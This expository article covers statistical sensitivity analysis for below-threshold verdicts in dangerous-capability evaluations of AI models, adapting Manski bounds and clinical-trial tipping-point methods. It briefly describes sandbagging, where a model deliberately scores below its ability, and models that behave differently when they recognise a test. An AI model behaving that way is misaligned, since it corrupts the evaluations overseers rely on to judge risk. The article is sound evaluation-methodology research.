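# Sensitivity analysis for under-elicitation: how large a gap would overturn a finding that an AI model is below a capability threshold

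## What a below-threshold verdict claims, and how incomplete elicitation can make it wrong

Sensitivity analysis is a family of statistical methods for measuring how much a conclusion depends on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. For instance, an epidemiologist who finds that a drug prevents heart attacks may ask how strongly some unrecorded habit of the patients would have to affect the outcome for the finding to disappear. A similar question arises in AI testing. Before a large model is released, the developer or a government institute often tests whether it can help with something dangerous, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a pathogen. Some of the reports conclude that the model falls below the level at which it would need stronger safeguards. That conclusion assumes that the testers brought out most of what the model can do. Sensitivity analysis for under-elicitation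 estimates how much ability the testers would have had to miss for the conclusion to be wrong.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. It is usually first stated in words rather than as a number. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a model that can help an amateur build a bioweapon and so "meaningfully" increase the amateur's ability to cause severe harm. Someone then has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count.

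Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) work through the steps for cybersecurity in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*. They imagine an official who worries about software developers who work at critical infrastructure and know the site but have no security training. They infer that such a developer would lack the ability to move from one machine to the next inside the network while running malicious code. One possible threshold is code that does this and that standard security products would probably miss. They ask that a threshold be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond strongly to the threat, and that experts who look at the results be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it.

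A below-threshold verdict is a report's conclusion that a model has not reached a capability threshold. Evaluators can rarely test the harmful act itself, for reasons of ethics or cost, so they build proxy tasks that resemble parts of it and count how many the model completes.

A below-threshold verdict claims an upper bound on the model's capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that produces a number which the model's score on a risk measure will not exceed in a particular deployment. The evaluators specify the risk measure, construct a proxy task, apply a procedure that aims to find the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate. However, test runs directly show only a lower bound, because a model that fails a task might complete it with a different prompt, different tools or a larger budget. *What AI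 evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds among the fundamental limits of evaluations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) attributes the difficulty to safety research having to demonstrate what nobody can make a system do, whereas mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do. Inferring an upper bound from test runs therefore requires a premise about how well the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities.

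### Elicitation, and why scores fall short

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning or more computation at run time. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose the largest risks, defines elicitation by its aim of accurately measuring the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained".

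Elicitation is partly a craft. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives its researchers a checklist that covers finding and fixing glaring failures, using external tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help. It treats the more intuitive parts of the work as norms that are still changing.

A model can score below its actual capability for ordinary reasons. A tool may malfunction, or the scaffold may cut the model off before it finishes. Safety training may lead the model to refuse a task it could do, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends testing models whose capabilities are not suppressed by such mitigations. The evaluators may also allow too little computation or use a scaffold that suits the tasks badly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) raised the token budget (the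 amount of text a model may read and write on a task) within a single simple scaffold. It describes its results as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate search strategies might change them materially.

A more unusual cause is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes this from "prosaic under-elicitation", where the evaluators did not find the right method, and says an argument from inability should address such failings. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sorts failed runs by whether better elicitation would plausibly fix them, which helps evaluators decide which failures to doubt as evidence of inability.

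The same three quantities apply whatever the cause of the under-elicitation. The measured score is the result the evaluators obtained with their elicitation. The reachable score is the result the relevant actor could obtain from the same model with the effort the threat model assumes. The elicitation gap is the reachable score minus the measured score, on a stated scale. If a model solves 20% of the test tasks and an attacker could get it to solve 35%, the gap is 15 percentage points.

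It can be unclear whether a model fine-tuned for elicitation is still "the same model." *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) raises this problem while discussing how to measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. It finds no clear standard way to do the elicitation, because heavy fine-tuning on examples like the test may teach the model new abilities, while light elicitation may leave sandbagging undetected. Whether elicitation uncovered an ability or taught it matters a good deal if the attacker can only write prompts. It may not matter much if the attacker can fine-tune, since that attacker ends up with the ability either way.

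### Whose effort defines the reachable score

A model therefore has no single reachable score. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. An ordinary user has a chat window and perhaps an afternoon. A well-funded attacker may write a dedicated scaffold, pay for thousands of attempts, and steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in order to fine-tune it. In six months, the developer will have techniques that neither of them has today. A measured score of 20% could be close to what the user can reach, 15 points below what the attacker can reach, and 35 points below what the developer can reach in six months. With a threshold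 of 50%, only the developer's gap would make the below-threshold verdict wrong.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind sets the target of elicitation as the score a model could likely reach with about as much enhancement as "a motivated bad actor would carry out". DeepMind acknowledges that this does not fix a stopping point, because there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance. Evaluators could put in more effort, weighted by quality, than any attacker would, but DeepMind considers that probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. Overall, it says, "it remains an open question how much elicitation effort is appropriate" for such an evaluation.

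Rules and company policies use similar standards but don't settle how much elicitation is enough. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), extrapolates the resources for elicitation to those available to the actors in each threat model. The graders gave it 75% on this criterion and asked for more detail on those resources, including fine-tuning compute. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU Code requires elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and matches both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use.

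An actor's resources can be specified quite precisely. For example, the Code's glossary describes one class of hostile outsiders as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on an operation. That definition concerns security threats, not elicitation, but if a verdict specified an actor in this way, readers would at least know which reachable score it was about.

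The date matters as well as the actor. Evaluators cannot test continuously, so developers set safety buffers, either in "effective compute" (a measure of training computation that allows for better algorithms) or in months, and choose a pass mark that should leave time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the full threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives a related reason for a large margin: improvements in scaffolding after release may make a model dangerous even if it was not when evaluators tested it. The EU Code also calls for a safety margin, and the UK AI Security Institute holds that confidence in an argument from inability should fall as scores approach the threshold. All of this is sensible, but evaluators can conclude little from a buffer in months or points until they compare it with a plausible elicitation gap.

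### Sampling error and under-elicitation

In an invented example, evaluators give a model 60 independent tasks, one attempt each, and it solves 12, a score of 20%. They decided beforehand that a model able to solve half of such tasks needs stronger safeguards, so the threshold is 50%. They issue a below-threshold verdict if a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the success rate is 50% or more. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would solve 12 or fewer of the 60 tasks about 1.6 times in a million, far less than 5%, so the evaluators report that the tested model is below the threshold.

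The same test yields a confidence limit. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the success rate $p$ at which 12 or fewer successes would have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{12}\binom{60}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{60-i}=0.05$$

The solution is $p = 0.304$, or about 30%. Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, limit. It allows for the possibility that the 60 tasks happened to be ones the model finds hard, and that another 60 of the same kind would have given a higher score. The verdict holds because even this upper limit is well below 50%.

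More tasks shrink this kind of error. If the model had solved 120 of 600 tasks, the measured score would still be 20%, but the upper limit would drop to about 22.9%, and with 1,200 of 6,000 it would drop to about 20.9%. Suppose, however, that the scaffold in all these tests lacked a tool with which the model would solve 55% of the tasks. The upper limit would still approach 20% as tasks were added. A larger test would estimate more precisely what the model does without the tool, and would make the evaluators more confident in a false verdict. Under-elicitation is a systematic error because it changes the quantity that the test estimates, and adding tasks under the same elicitation does not correct that.

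Two papers from 2026 work out what a negative result can support. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats the negative finding as a one-sided hypothesis test, like the one in the example, which puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. The evaluator fixes a safety threshold $p_0$, runs $n$ independent trials, counts $k$ successes and asks whether the result justifies concluding that the true capability rate is below $p_0$.

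How easily an evaluation can meet that burden depends on its power, the probability that the test concludes the rate is below the threshold when it really is. Small evaluations have little power when the threshold is low. Thirty trials without a success leave an upper limit of 9.5%, so they cannot support a claim that the rate is below 5%. That claim requires at least 59 trials without a success. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests, power curves, and a sequential procedure that lets the evaluator check the evidence as trials come in and stop once it suffices. The procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They apply these tools to published data and find that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings lack power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims, though their abstract does not name the evaluations.

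Trials that compare people working with and without a model's help face the reverse problem. They usually start from the hypothesis that the model makes no difference, so a small study tends to produce the reassuring result by default. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and recommends at least 95% power. It also recommends replacing claims of "no significant difference" with equivalence tests, which must show that any effect lies within limits set in advance.

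More statistical power would not have helped in the invented example. If the model's success rate under the evaluators' procedure is 20%, a test with 60 tasks is enough to conclude, more than 99% of the time, that the rate is below 50%. The "true capability rate" in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test is the rate at which independent trials succeed under whatever elicitation the evaluators used, and their abstract has no term for a better procedure. Applying the result to an attacker therefore requires assuming that the attacker could do no better than the evaluators.

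*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from APIsec Research Labs, adds elicitation to the formula. Kaur first considers how far belief should shift when a model produces no harmful output on a benchmark, which depends on how rare the harm is. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred has a 0.5% chance of giving none in 520 prompts, but at one prompt in a thousand the chance is 59%. To keep that chance below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts in the first case and 2,995 in the second. These figures assume the prompts are independent. Prompts that come from a few templates carry less information. With ten prompts per template family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, the variance is 1.9 times as large, so 60 tasks would be worth about 32 independent ones.

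So far this is sampling error again. Kaur then points out that a harm rate does not belong to the model alone. It also depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and a change in any of these changes the number while the model stays as it was. Kaur therefore replaces the harm rate with two probabilities: $q_1$, that the procedure elicits the harm if the model is dangerous, and $q_0$, that it does so if the model is acceptable. When $n$ independent attempts all come up empty, the odds that the model is dangerous change by the factor

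$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}$$

With $q_1$ at 90% and $q_0$ at 10%, a single failed campaign divides the odds by nine. If weak elicitation brought $q_1$ down to 30%, the same failure would divide them by less than 1.3. The exponent $n$ can also be set too high, because it should count only independent attempts. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last, has run only one trial. Similarly, five teams that all lack the same technique ought not to be counted as five independent trials.

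To learn $q_1$, evaluators need a positive control: a reference model that they know has the capability, so they can measure how often their procedure finds it. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but hardly ever publish how often their procedure succeeded on them, so readers can't judge how strong the evidence from a negative result is. Using a published rate also assumes that the procedure works as well on the model under test as on the reference model. It may work less well, for example if the model under test recognises the test and behaves differently. When a harmful output is rare, Kaur gives a negative result practically no weight as evidence that no elicitation procedure could produce that output, however many prompts were tried.

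Few published verdicts, then, include a number showing how much their elicitation missed. Without that number, a reader can still work out the tipping point, which is the smallest elicitation gap at which the below-threshold verdict no longer holds. Scores can also be too high, for instance when a model has memorised solutions from its training data, but the calculation treats counted successes as real and only the failures as uncertain. In the invented example, its inputs are 12 successes, 48 failures and a threshold of 50%.

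## Worst-case bounds: what the score shows with no assumption about elicitation

The calculation rests on the economist Charles Manski's work on what researchers can conclude when some of the information they need is missing. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) deals with the average effect of a treatment that some people take and others do not. To find that effect, researchers need to know how everyone would have fared with the treatment, but they can observe this only for the people who took it.

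*Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, goes through the argument. Let $Y_1$ be a person's outcome with the treatment, and let $D$ be 1 for people who took it and 0 for people who did not. The average outcome if everyone took the treatment is then

$$E[Y_1]=E[Y_1\mid D=1]\Pr(D=1)+E[Y_1\mid D=0]\Pr(D=0)$$

Researchers can estimate everything on the right except $E[Y_1\mid D=0]$. If they assume that the two groups would respond alike, they get a single answer. Manski instead put in the lowest and highest values that the missing term could take. For example, if 60% of patients took a drug and 70% of those recovered, then 42% of all patients took the drug and recovered. If the other 40% had also taken it, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so the recovery rate if everyone took the drug lies between 42% and 82%.

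Economists call such a range identification bounds, meaning the values of an unknown quantity that are consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. A larger study of the same kind would not narrow the range, because it still would not show how the untreated patients would have fared with treatment. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, writes that "data alone do not suffice" for inference, which always requires assumptions about the population and the sampling process. He starts with the weakest assumptions and sees how much each further one narrows the range.

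### The bounds for a capability test

Evaluators face a similar gap. They know which tasks the model solved. For each task it failed, they do not know whether it would have succeeded with the elicitation that defines the reachable score. If it would have, the failure is a false failure. Let $p$ be the measured score and $L$ the share of failures that are false. If every counted success is real, then

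$$\text{reachable score}=p+L(1-p)$$

If we assume nothing about $L$, it can be anything from 0 to 1, so the reachable score can be anything from $p$ to 100%. In the invented example, this range is 20% to 100%, which includes the 50% threshold and any other threshold above the measured score. Evaluators therefore cannot conclude from the data alone that the model is below the threshold, however many tasks they run.

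The data can, however, show that a model is not below the threshold. If the model had solved 33 of the 60 tasks, its reachable score on that set would be at least 55% for any value of $L$. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives a similar asymmetry between lower and upper bounds from the limits of what an evaluator can distinguish.

Applying Manski's bounds to capability tests is an adaptation. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) covers a closely related problem, in which language models are used as labellers. For instance, researchers might ask several models whether each comment in a collection is toxic, in order to estimate the share that is. Without any assumption about the models' errors, the true share can be anything from 0 to 100%. The lower bound is zero because a "toxic" label may be wrong, whereas the capability calculation treats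 successes as real.

Chen and colleagues then add an assumption that most people would accept: toxic comments attract at least as many "toxic" labels as harmless ones do. The range does not shrink, because the assumption still permits labels that carry no information. A comparable assumption in capability testing would be that a model able to do a task passes the test at least as often as a model unable to do it, which still allows for a test that both models pass equally often. Asking more models, or the same model more often, does not solve the problem either if their errors may share a cause. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the range narrows when researchers add an outside figure, such as a measured limit on how often a labeller misses a toxic comment.

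If we know how often tests miss things, we can also estimate the likely size of the error. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and estimate a model's level as the highest that any test detects. They assume that tests give no false positives, so the estimate cannot exceed the true level and on average falls short of it. (They call this bias positive, but their formula, the expected estimate minus the true level, gives a negative number.) The shortfall depends on test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect danger around a given level. If sensitivity is the same at every level, the shortfall settles at about one divided by the sensitivity.

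Evaluators are more likely to miss a crossing when there are gaps in the tests just above the threshold. In a purely illustrative example from Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With fairly low but constant sensitivity, the chance of never noticing that a model has crossed the threshold is just under 10%. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 at level 6 and above, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests, the chance rises to 40%. Bova and colleagues expect that evaluators will usually find it hard to quantify how their estimate is distributed, so in practice their model is more useful for explaining why scores run low than for estimating by how much.

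### A limit on false failures

The simplest useful assumption is that at most a share $L$ of the failures are false. The reachable score then lies between $p$ and $p+L(1-p)$. The below-threshold verdict holds as long as the upper end stays under the threshold $T$. Setting the upper end equal to $T$ and solving for $L$ gives the tipping point:

$$L^*=\frac{T-p}{1-p}$$

In the example, $L^*$ is 0.30 divided by 0.80, or 37.5%, which is 18 of the 48 failures. With 17 false failures, the model could have solved 29 of the 60 tasks, or 48.3%. With 18, it could have solved 30, or 50%, which would overturn the verdict.

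The tipping point shrinks as the measured score approaches the threshold. A model that scores 45% against a threshold of 50% would reach the threshold if about 9% of its failures were false. A verdict based on a very low score can also be fragile if the threshold is low. When the model solves nothing, the formula reduces to $L^*=T$, so with a threshold of 10%, three false failures are enough to overturn a verdict based on thirty failures in thirty attempts.

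The formula combines two assumptions that Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues (2020) treat separately in *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error*. The first is that errors run in one direction, so a test can miss successes but not record false ones. The second is that the proportion of errors has a limit. The paper shows how to write such assumptions as linear constraints and compute the highest and lowest values that satisfy them all. This would be useful for evaluations that award partial credit. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome runs from 0 to 5 and at most 1% of observations are wrong by more than two points. Evaluators could make the same kind of assumption about a task graded in stages, though they would again need a basis for the limit.

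### Errors that depend on the task and errors that do not

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, assume that at most a share $\lambda$ of all the data is in error. Their working paper led to a 1995 article in *Econometrica*, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. "Contaminated" and "corrupted" refer to different assumptions about where the errors fall, and the difference matters for AI tests.

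In the corrupted case, errors may fall on any observations, including those where they distort the result most, so the upper limit on a proportion is the observed proportion plus $\lambda$. In the contaminated case, whether an observation is in error does not depend on its true value, so the upper limit is the observed proportion divided by $1-\lambda$.

Horowitz and Manski illustrate both with American household incomes in 1989. The Census Bureau had failed to interview some households and received incomplete answers from others, and it had filled the gaps with estimates. From its published figures, they calculated that at most 12.1% of households were affected. In the official data, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. If nothing is known about the households with missing answers, the true figure for reported income could be anywhere from 39.4% to 63.6%. If those households were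 no different from the others, the range narrows to between 44.8% and 58.6%.

A missing tool in an AI evaluation is a case of corruption, since it affects the tasks that need the tool. In the invented example, 18 affected tasks out of 60 would be enough to overturn the verdict, so the tipping point for $\lambda$ is 30%. Random crashes are a case of contamination. If the test server crashed on some runs and the software recorded each crash as a failure, the evaluators could in principle discard those runs. The model solved 12 tasks, so its success rate on the remaining runs would be 50% if 24 runs remained. That would require the server to have crashed on 36 of the 60 runs, or 60%.

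The two figures are consistent. If the model could solve half the tasks, about half of the 36 crashed runs would have been successes, which again makes 18 false failures. But an evaluator who wrongly treated a missing tool as a random fault would think it takes twice as many errors to overturn the verdict as it does. Most causes of under-elicitation affect some tasks more than others. For example, a token limit cuts off long tasks, and safety training leads to refusals on the tasks that look most harmful. The corrupted case is therefore the safer default.

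This work also connects the tipping point to the breakdown point in robust statistics, which is the largest fraction of bad data that a statistic can tolerate before it could take an extreme value. The median has a much higher breakdown point than the mean, which a single bad value can shift by any amount. Horowitz and Manski define an "identification breakdown" point for bounds, at which the range reaches the edge of what is possible. With successes taken as real, the range in the invented example reaches 100% only if all 48 failures, or 80% of the results, are false. The tipping point comes much earlier, at 30% of the results, because the verdict fails as soon as the range includes the threshold.

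A verdict may depend on more than one doubtful assumption. The econometricians Matthew Masten and Alexandre Poirier use the term "breakdown frontier" for the boundary between the combinations of assumptions under which a conclusion holds and those under which it fails. In the invented example, some of the 12 successes might be memorised solutions. Each one the evaluators exclude raises by one the number of false failures needed to overturn the verdict, from 18 with none excluded to 21 with three and 30 with all 12. A line through these points is the frontier. Treating every success as real is the most cautious assumption, because it gives the lowest number.

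### The same tipping point on other scales

Evaluators and developers report the effect of better elicitation on different scales, such as a gain of ten points or a doubling of the score from a new scaffold. To compare a tipping point with such evidence, readers need both on the same scale. The table gives the formula for the tipping point on each scale and its value in the invented example. The last two columns show how the same effect on that scale would change a measured score of 5% or 40%.

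| Scale | Tipping point | Example (20%, threshold 50%) | 5% would become | 40% would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures that are false | $(T-p)/(1-p)$ | 37.5% | 40.6% | 62.5% |
| Percentage points | $T-p$ | 30 points | 35% | 70% |
| Ratio of scores | $T/p$ | 2.5 | 12.5% | 100% |
| Odds ratio | $T(1-p)/[p(1-T)]$ | 4 | 17.4% | 72.7% |
| Recovery share | $p/T$ | 40% | 12.5% | 100% |

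All five describe the same gap at a measured score of 20%. They diverge elsewhere because each holds something different constant.

The share of false failures is a natural measure to use when someone has read the failed runs and found what fraction were fixable. Applying it to another model means assuming that the same fraction of that model's failures would be fixable. This is a strong assumption for a weak model, which may fail most tasks because it lacks the ability, and it is why the adjustment raises a score of 5% to 40.6%.

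Stating the elicitation gap in percentage points assumes that better elicitation would add the same number of solved tasks for every model. That makes sense if 18 of the 60 tasks need a web browser, the scaffold had none, and every model under comparison would solve those tasks with one. But adding a fixed number of points to a high score can push the total above 100%.

The recovery share is the measured score divided by the reachable score, and the ratio is its inverse. The recovery share stays constant if an obstacle, such as random crashes, blocks a fixed fraction of the tasks that a model could otherwise solve. If evaluators know that they recover at least a share $a$ of the reachable score, that score is at most $p/a$, where $p$ is the measured score. Chen and colleagues derive a bound of this form for labellers. The bound breaks down when the measured score is zero, which is common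 in tests for dangerous capabilities. Zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero, so no ratio can reach the threshold, and the recovery share at the tipping point is 0%, however few tasks the evaluators ran. The share of false failures and the gap in percentage points remain usable in this case.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. Raising a score from 20% to 50% raises the odds from 0.25 to 1, which is an odds ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds can never produce a score above 100%, and it changes scores near the middle more than scores near either end. An odds ratio is a reasonable way to measure the elicitation gap if better elicitation acts like a fixed increase in ability on tasks of varying difficulty.

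Some evaluations report a time horizon instead of a score. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If $H_T$ is the threshold horizon and $H$ the measured one, the tipping point is the factor $H_T/H$, or in doublings

$$\log_2\frac{H_T}{H}$$

If the measured horizon is one hour and the threshold is eight hours, the evaluators would have had to understate the horizon by a factor of eight, or three doublings, for the model to reach the threshold. Measuring the gap in doublings assumes that better elicitation multiplies the length of task a model can manage by the same factor for every model. If success rates fall along a logistic curve as the logarithm of task length rises, a fixed number of doublings is also a fixed odds ratio on every task.

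A time horizon, however, has no maximum, so its worst case without assumptions is infinite. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung and Kang, 2026) lists Manski's 1990 bounds among the methods that require bounded outcomes, because Manski's method fills in the missing term with the most extreme values possible. The tipping point, measured in doublings, is still well defined.

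Re-tests of real models can help show which scale best fits the gaps that evaluators have observed. Until that is settled, a report could state the tipping point on two or three scales with little extra work, because a single figure can mislead. For example, a reader who sees "2.5 times" may recall a scaffold that tripled another model's score from 2% to 6%, and conclude that the verdict is in doubt. But that scaffold added only 4 percentage points, and overturning the verdict would take 30.

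### Adding sampling error

The calculation so far takes the 20% as exact. The reachable score rises with the success rate, so evaluators can allow for sampling error by replacing $p$ with the one-sided 95% upper limit, $u$, which was about 30.4% in the example:

$$L^*_{95}=\frac{T-u}{1-u}$$

The result is 28%, down from 37.5%. With 120 successes in 600 tasks it would be about 35%, and with 1,200 in 6,000 about 37%. More tasks bring the figure closer to 37.5% but never past it. Reporting both numbers would show how much of the fragility comes from the small sample.

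Econometricians have studied the more general problem of confidence intervals for quantities that the data only bound. Earlier methods aimed to cover the whole identification range with a fixed probability. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed intervals that cover the true value instead. This weaker requirement allows shorter intervals, since the true value cannot be close to both ends of a wide range. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed that their final result relied on an unstated assumption about how precisely the data estimate another quantity in the calculation, and offered alternatives. A below-threshold verdict needs only an upper limit, and the exact limit used above does not rely on that assumption.

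### A precedent: COVID-19 infection rates

The closest worked precedent is Manski and Molinari (2020). *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* estimates how many people had caught the virus when health authorities had tested very few and the tests missed some infections. The following figures come from the April 2020 draft of the paper, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 2021.

Medical experts believed that a positive swab was almost always right, but that a negative one might result from a poor-quality sample or a blocked instrument. Manski and Molinari therefore counted every positive as a real infection and assumed that between 10% and 40% of negatives were false. In the state of New York, 40.8% of the people tested by 6 April had a positive result. The highest possible infection rate among the tested was

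$$0.408+0.40\times(1-0.408)=0.645$$

This is the formula $p+L(1-p)$, with positive swabs in the place of solved tasks. The corresponding lower limit is 46.7%.

They had no firm basis for the figures of 10% and 40%. They looked at a study of rapid influenza tests, in which about 15% of negative results were wrong, and at press reports that experts put the rate of false negatives at 30% or more. But they could not tell whether the experts meant the share of negative results that were wrong or the share of infected people who tested negative.

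Evaluators could run into the same ambiguity. At the tipping point in the invented example, 18 of the 48 failures are false (37.5%), and the evaluators have missed 18 of the 30 tasks that the model could solve (60%). Suppose an experiment finds that a testing procedure misses 50% of the tasks that models can solve. A reader who compared this with 37.5% would wrongly conclude that the verdict was overturned. The right comparison is with 60%, so the verdict holds. A measured score of 20% would mean a reachable score of 40%, which is still below the threshold.

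Manski and Molinari also had to account for untested people, who made up more than 98% of New York State's population. With no assumption about them, the possible infection rates for the state covered a range of at least 98 percentage points. Authorities mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been in close contact with a known case, so it was reasonable to assume that untested people were infected no more often than tested ones. With that assumption, the infection rate was between 0.8% and 64.5%.

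AI evaluators also care about tasks they have not tested, including the harmful act itself. The upper limit carries over to those tasks in the same way if they are at least as hard for the model as the tasks in the test. Evaluators would need evidence for this, because proxy tasks can be harder than the harmful act in some respects, for instance if the test forbids help that a real attacker would have.

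The analogy with virus testing is weaker in two places. First, the score a model can reach depends on who is using it and how much effort they make, whereas whether a person has caught a virus doesn't depend on who tests them. Second, repeating an evaluation does less to reveal its false failures. A repeat swab may detect a virus that a poor first swab missed, but a repeat run with the same inadequate scaffold will probably fail for the same reason as the original.

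### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

An official deciding whether a developer may release a model can do little with a range of 20% to 100%. Even with an assumption about $L$, the range may be too wide to support a decision. Manski and Molinari's ranges for infection rates were still roughly 50 to 64 percentage points wide.

They answered that getting narrower bounds from the data would require stronger assumptions, for which they saw no credible basis. Readers who thought they could justify such assumptions were free to add them and recalculate. Finkelstein and colleagues take the same view, and complain that analysts often choose implausibly strong assumptions to get a single answer.

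Horowitz and Manski consider a sharper version of the objection, that reporting bounds requires committing to a limit on how common errors are, while reporting a single estimate does not. They reply that without such a limit nobody can tell how far the estimate may be from the truth. This seems right, and it applies to capability reports. Evaluators who conclude from a score of 20% that a model is below the threshold have assumed, whether or not they say so, that fewer than 18 of the 48 failures are false, and calculating the tipping point makes that assumption explicit.

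Wide bounds can also be informative. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died by 6 April 2020. Manski and Molinari's bounds put the fatality rate among everyone infected between 0.1% and 8.6%, entirely below the figure for confirmed cases. Similarly, if evaluators had good evidence that at most 20% of failures were false, the reachable score in the invented example would lie between 20% and 36%, and the verdict would hold.

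Manski's position has a weakness, because someone still has to choose the limit and the result depends heavily on it. Had Manski and Molinari assumed that at most 20% of negative swabs were false, their upper bound for New York would have been 52.6% instead of 64.5%. A developer that wants to release a model could likewise choose a convenient limit. If evaluators report the tipping point, they don't have to make that choice, but readers must judge whether 37.5% is a lot. Readers learn what they would have to believe to reject the verdict, but without evidence about false failures they can't tell whether to believe it.

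Better evidence can narrow the range without untested assumptions. Manski and Molinari called for random testing and firmer knowledge of how often negative results were wrong. Using toxicity labels, Chen and colleagues roughly halved the width of their range by including separate accuracy figures for each of three language models instead of only counting votes. Evaluators could also examine the individual failures. In the invented example, the worst case drops below the threshold once they establish that at least 31 of the 48 failures are genuine, since at most 17 can then be false. They would need evidence that a capable attacker could not have got the model to complete those 31 tasks, which is harder to obtain than evidence that the evaluators could not.

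## Treating failed runs as missing data: tipping-point analysis

The worst-case calculation treats all 48 failures in the invented example alike. Test logs usually contain more detail. The model may have refused one task, run out of tokens on another and given a wrong answer to a third, and these failures are not equally good evidence that it lacks the ability. Statisticians face a similar problem when patients drop out of clinical trials, and handle it with tipping-point analysis.

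### Missing outcomes in clinical trials

Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo and some patients leave before the final visit. Their outcomes are missing completely at random if the reason they left had nothing to do with their health, such as a clinic losing some records. The outcomes are missing at random if the patients who left would have fared like those who stayed and had similar records up to that point. The outcomes are missing not at random if the patients who left would have fared differently from those similar patients, perhaps because the drug had stopped working for them.

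As with Manski's untreated patients, the data cannot show which of these is true. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) therefore varies the assumption about the missing outcomes. Let $\mu_1$ be the average outcome of the patients whose outcome is known, and $\mu_0$ the average for those whose outcome is missing. The Council writes $\mu_0=\mu_1+\Delta$ and repeats the analysis for a range of values of $\Delta$ (delta). In this simple case, a delta of zero means that the outcomes are missing at random. For yes-or-no outcomes, delta is instead a difference in log odds, which keeps $\mu_0$ between 0 and 1.

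Statisticians often fill in, or impute, the missing outcomes. A model fitted to the recorded data predicts each missing value with some random variation, and the software repeats this many times so that the final result reflects the uncertainty in the predictions. The analyst then adds the same penalty, called the delta adjustment, to every filled-in value in the drug group and increases it until the conclusion changes. The smallest penalty that does this is the tipping point.

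*R Tipping Point (Delta Adjustment)*, a tutorial from the software-comparison project CAMIS, applies the method to an antidepressant trial with 84 patients on the drug and 88 on placebo. About a quarter of each group stopped treatment early, so their later scores are missing. With no penalty, the drug group improved by 2.8 points more than the placebo group on a scale of depression symptoms, with a p-value of 0.013. A one-point penalty reduces the advantage to 2.5 points and raises the p-value to 0.024. The p-value rises to 0.042 at two points and 0.071 at three. By interpolation, it reaches 0.05 at a penalty of 2.27 points, which is the tipping point.

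At that penalty, the difference is no longer statistically significant, but the drug group is still ahead by 2.2 points. Even a penalty of eight points, the largest in the tutorial, leaves it ahead by 0.8 points. Each point of penalty lowers the estimated advantage by about 0.24 points, because about 24% of the drug group have missing scores. If that continued, the advantage would reach zero at a penalty of roughly 11.5 points, about five times the penalty at which the difference loses significance.

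### Judging whether a delta is plausible

The National Research Council suggests treating a result as equivocal if plausible values of delta would overturn it, and giving little weight to analyses that rest on extreme assumptions. It sets no general cut-off, because plausibility depends on medical knowledge about the particular trial. It also recommends requiring reports of clinical trials to examine how sensitive their findings are to assumptions about missing data.

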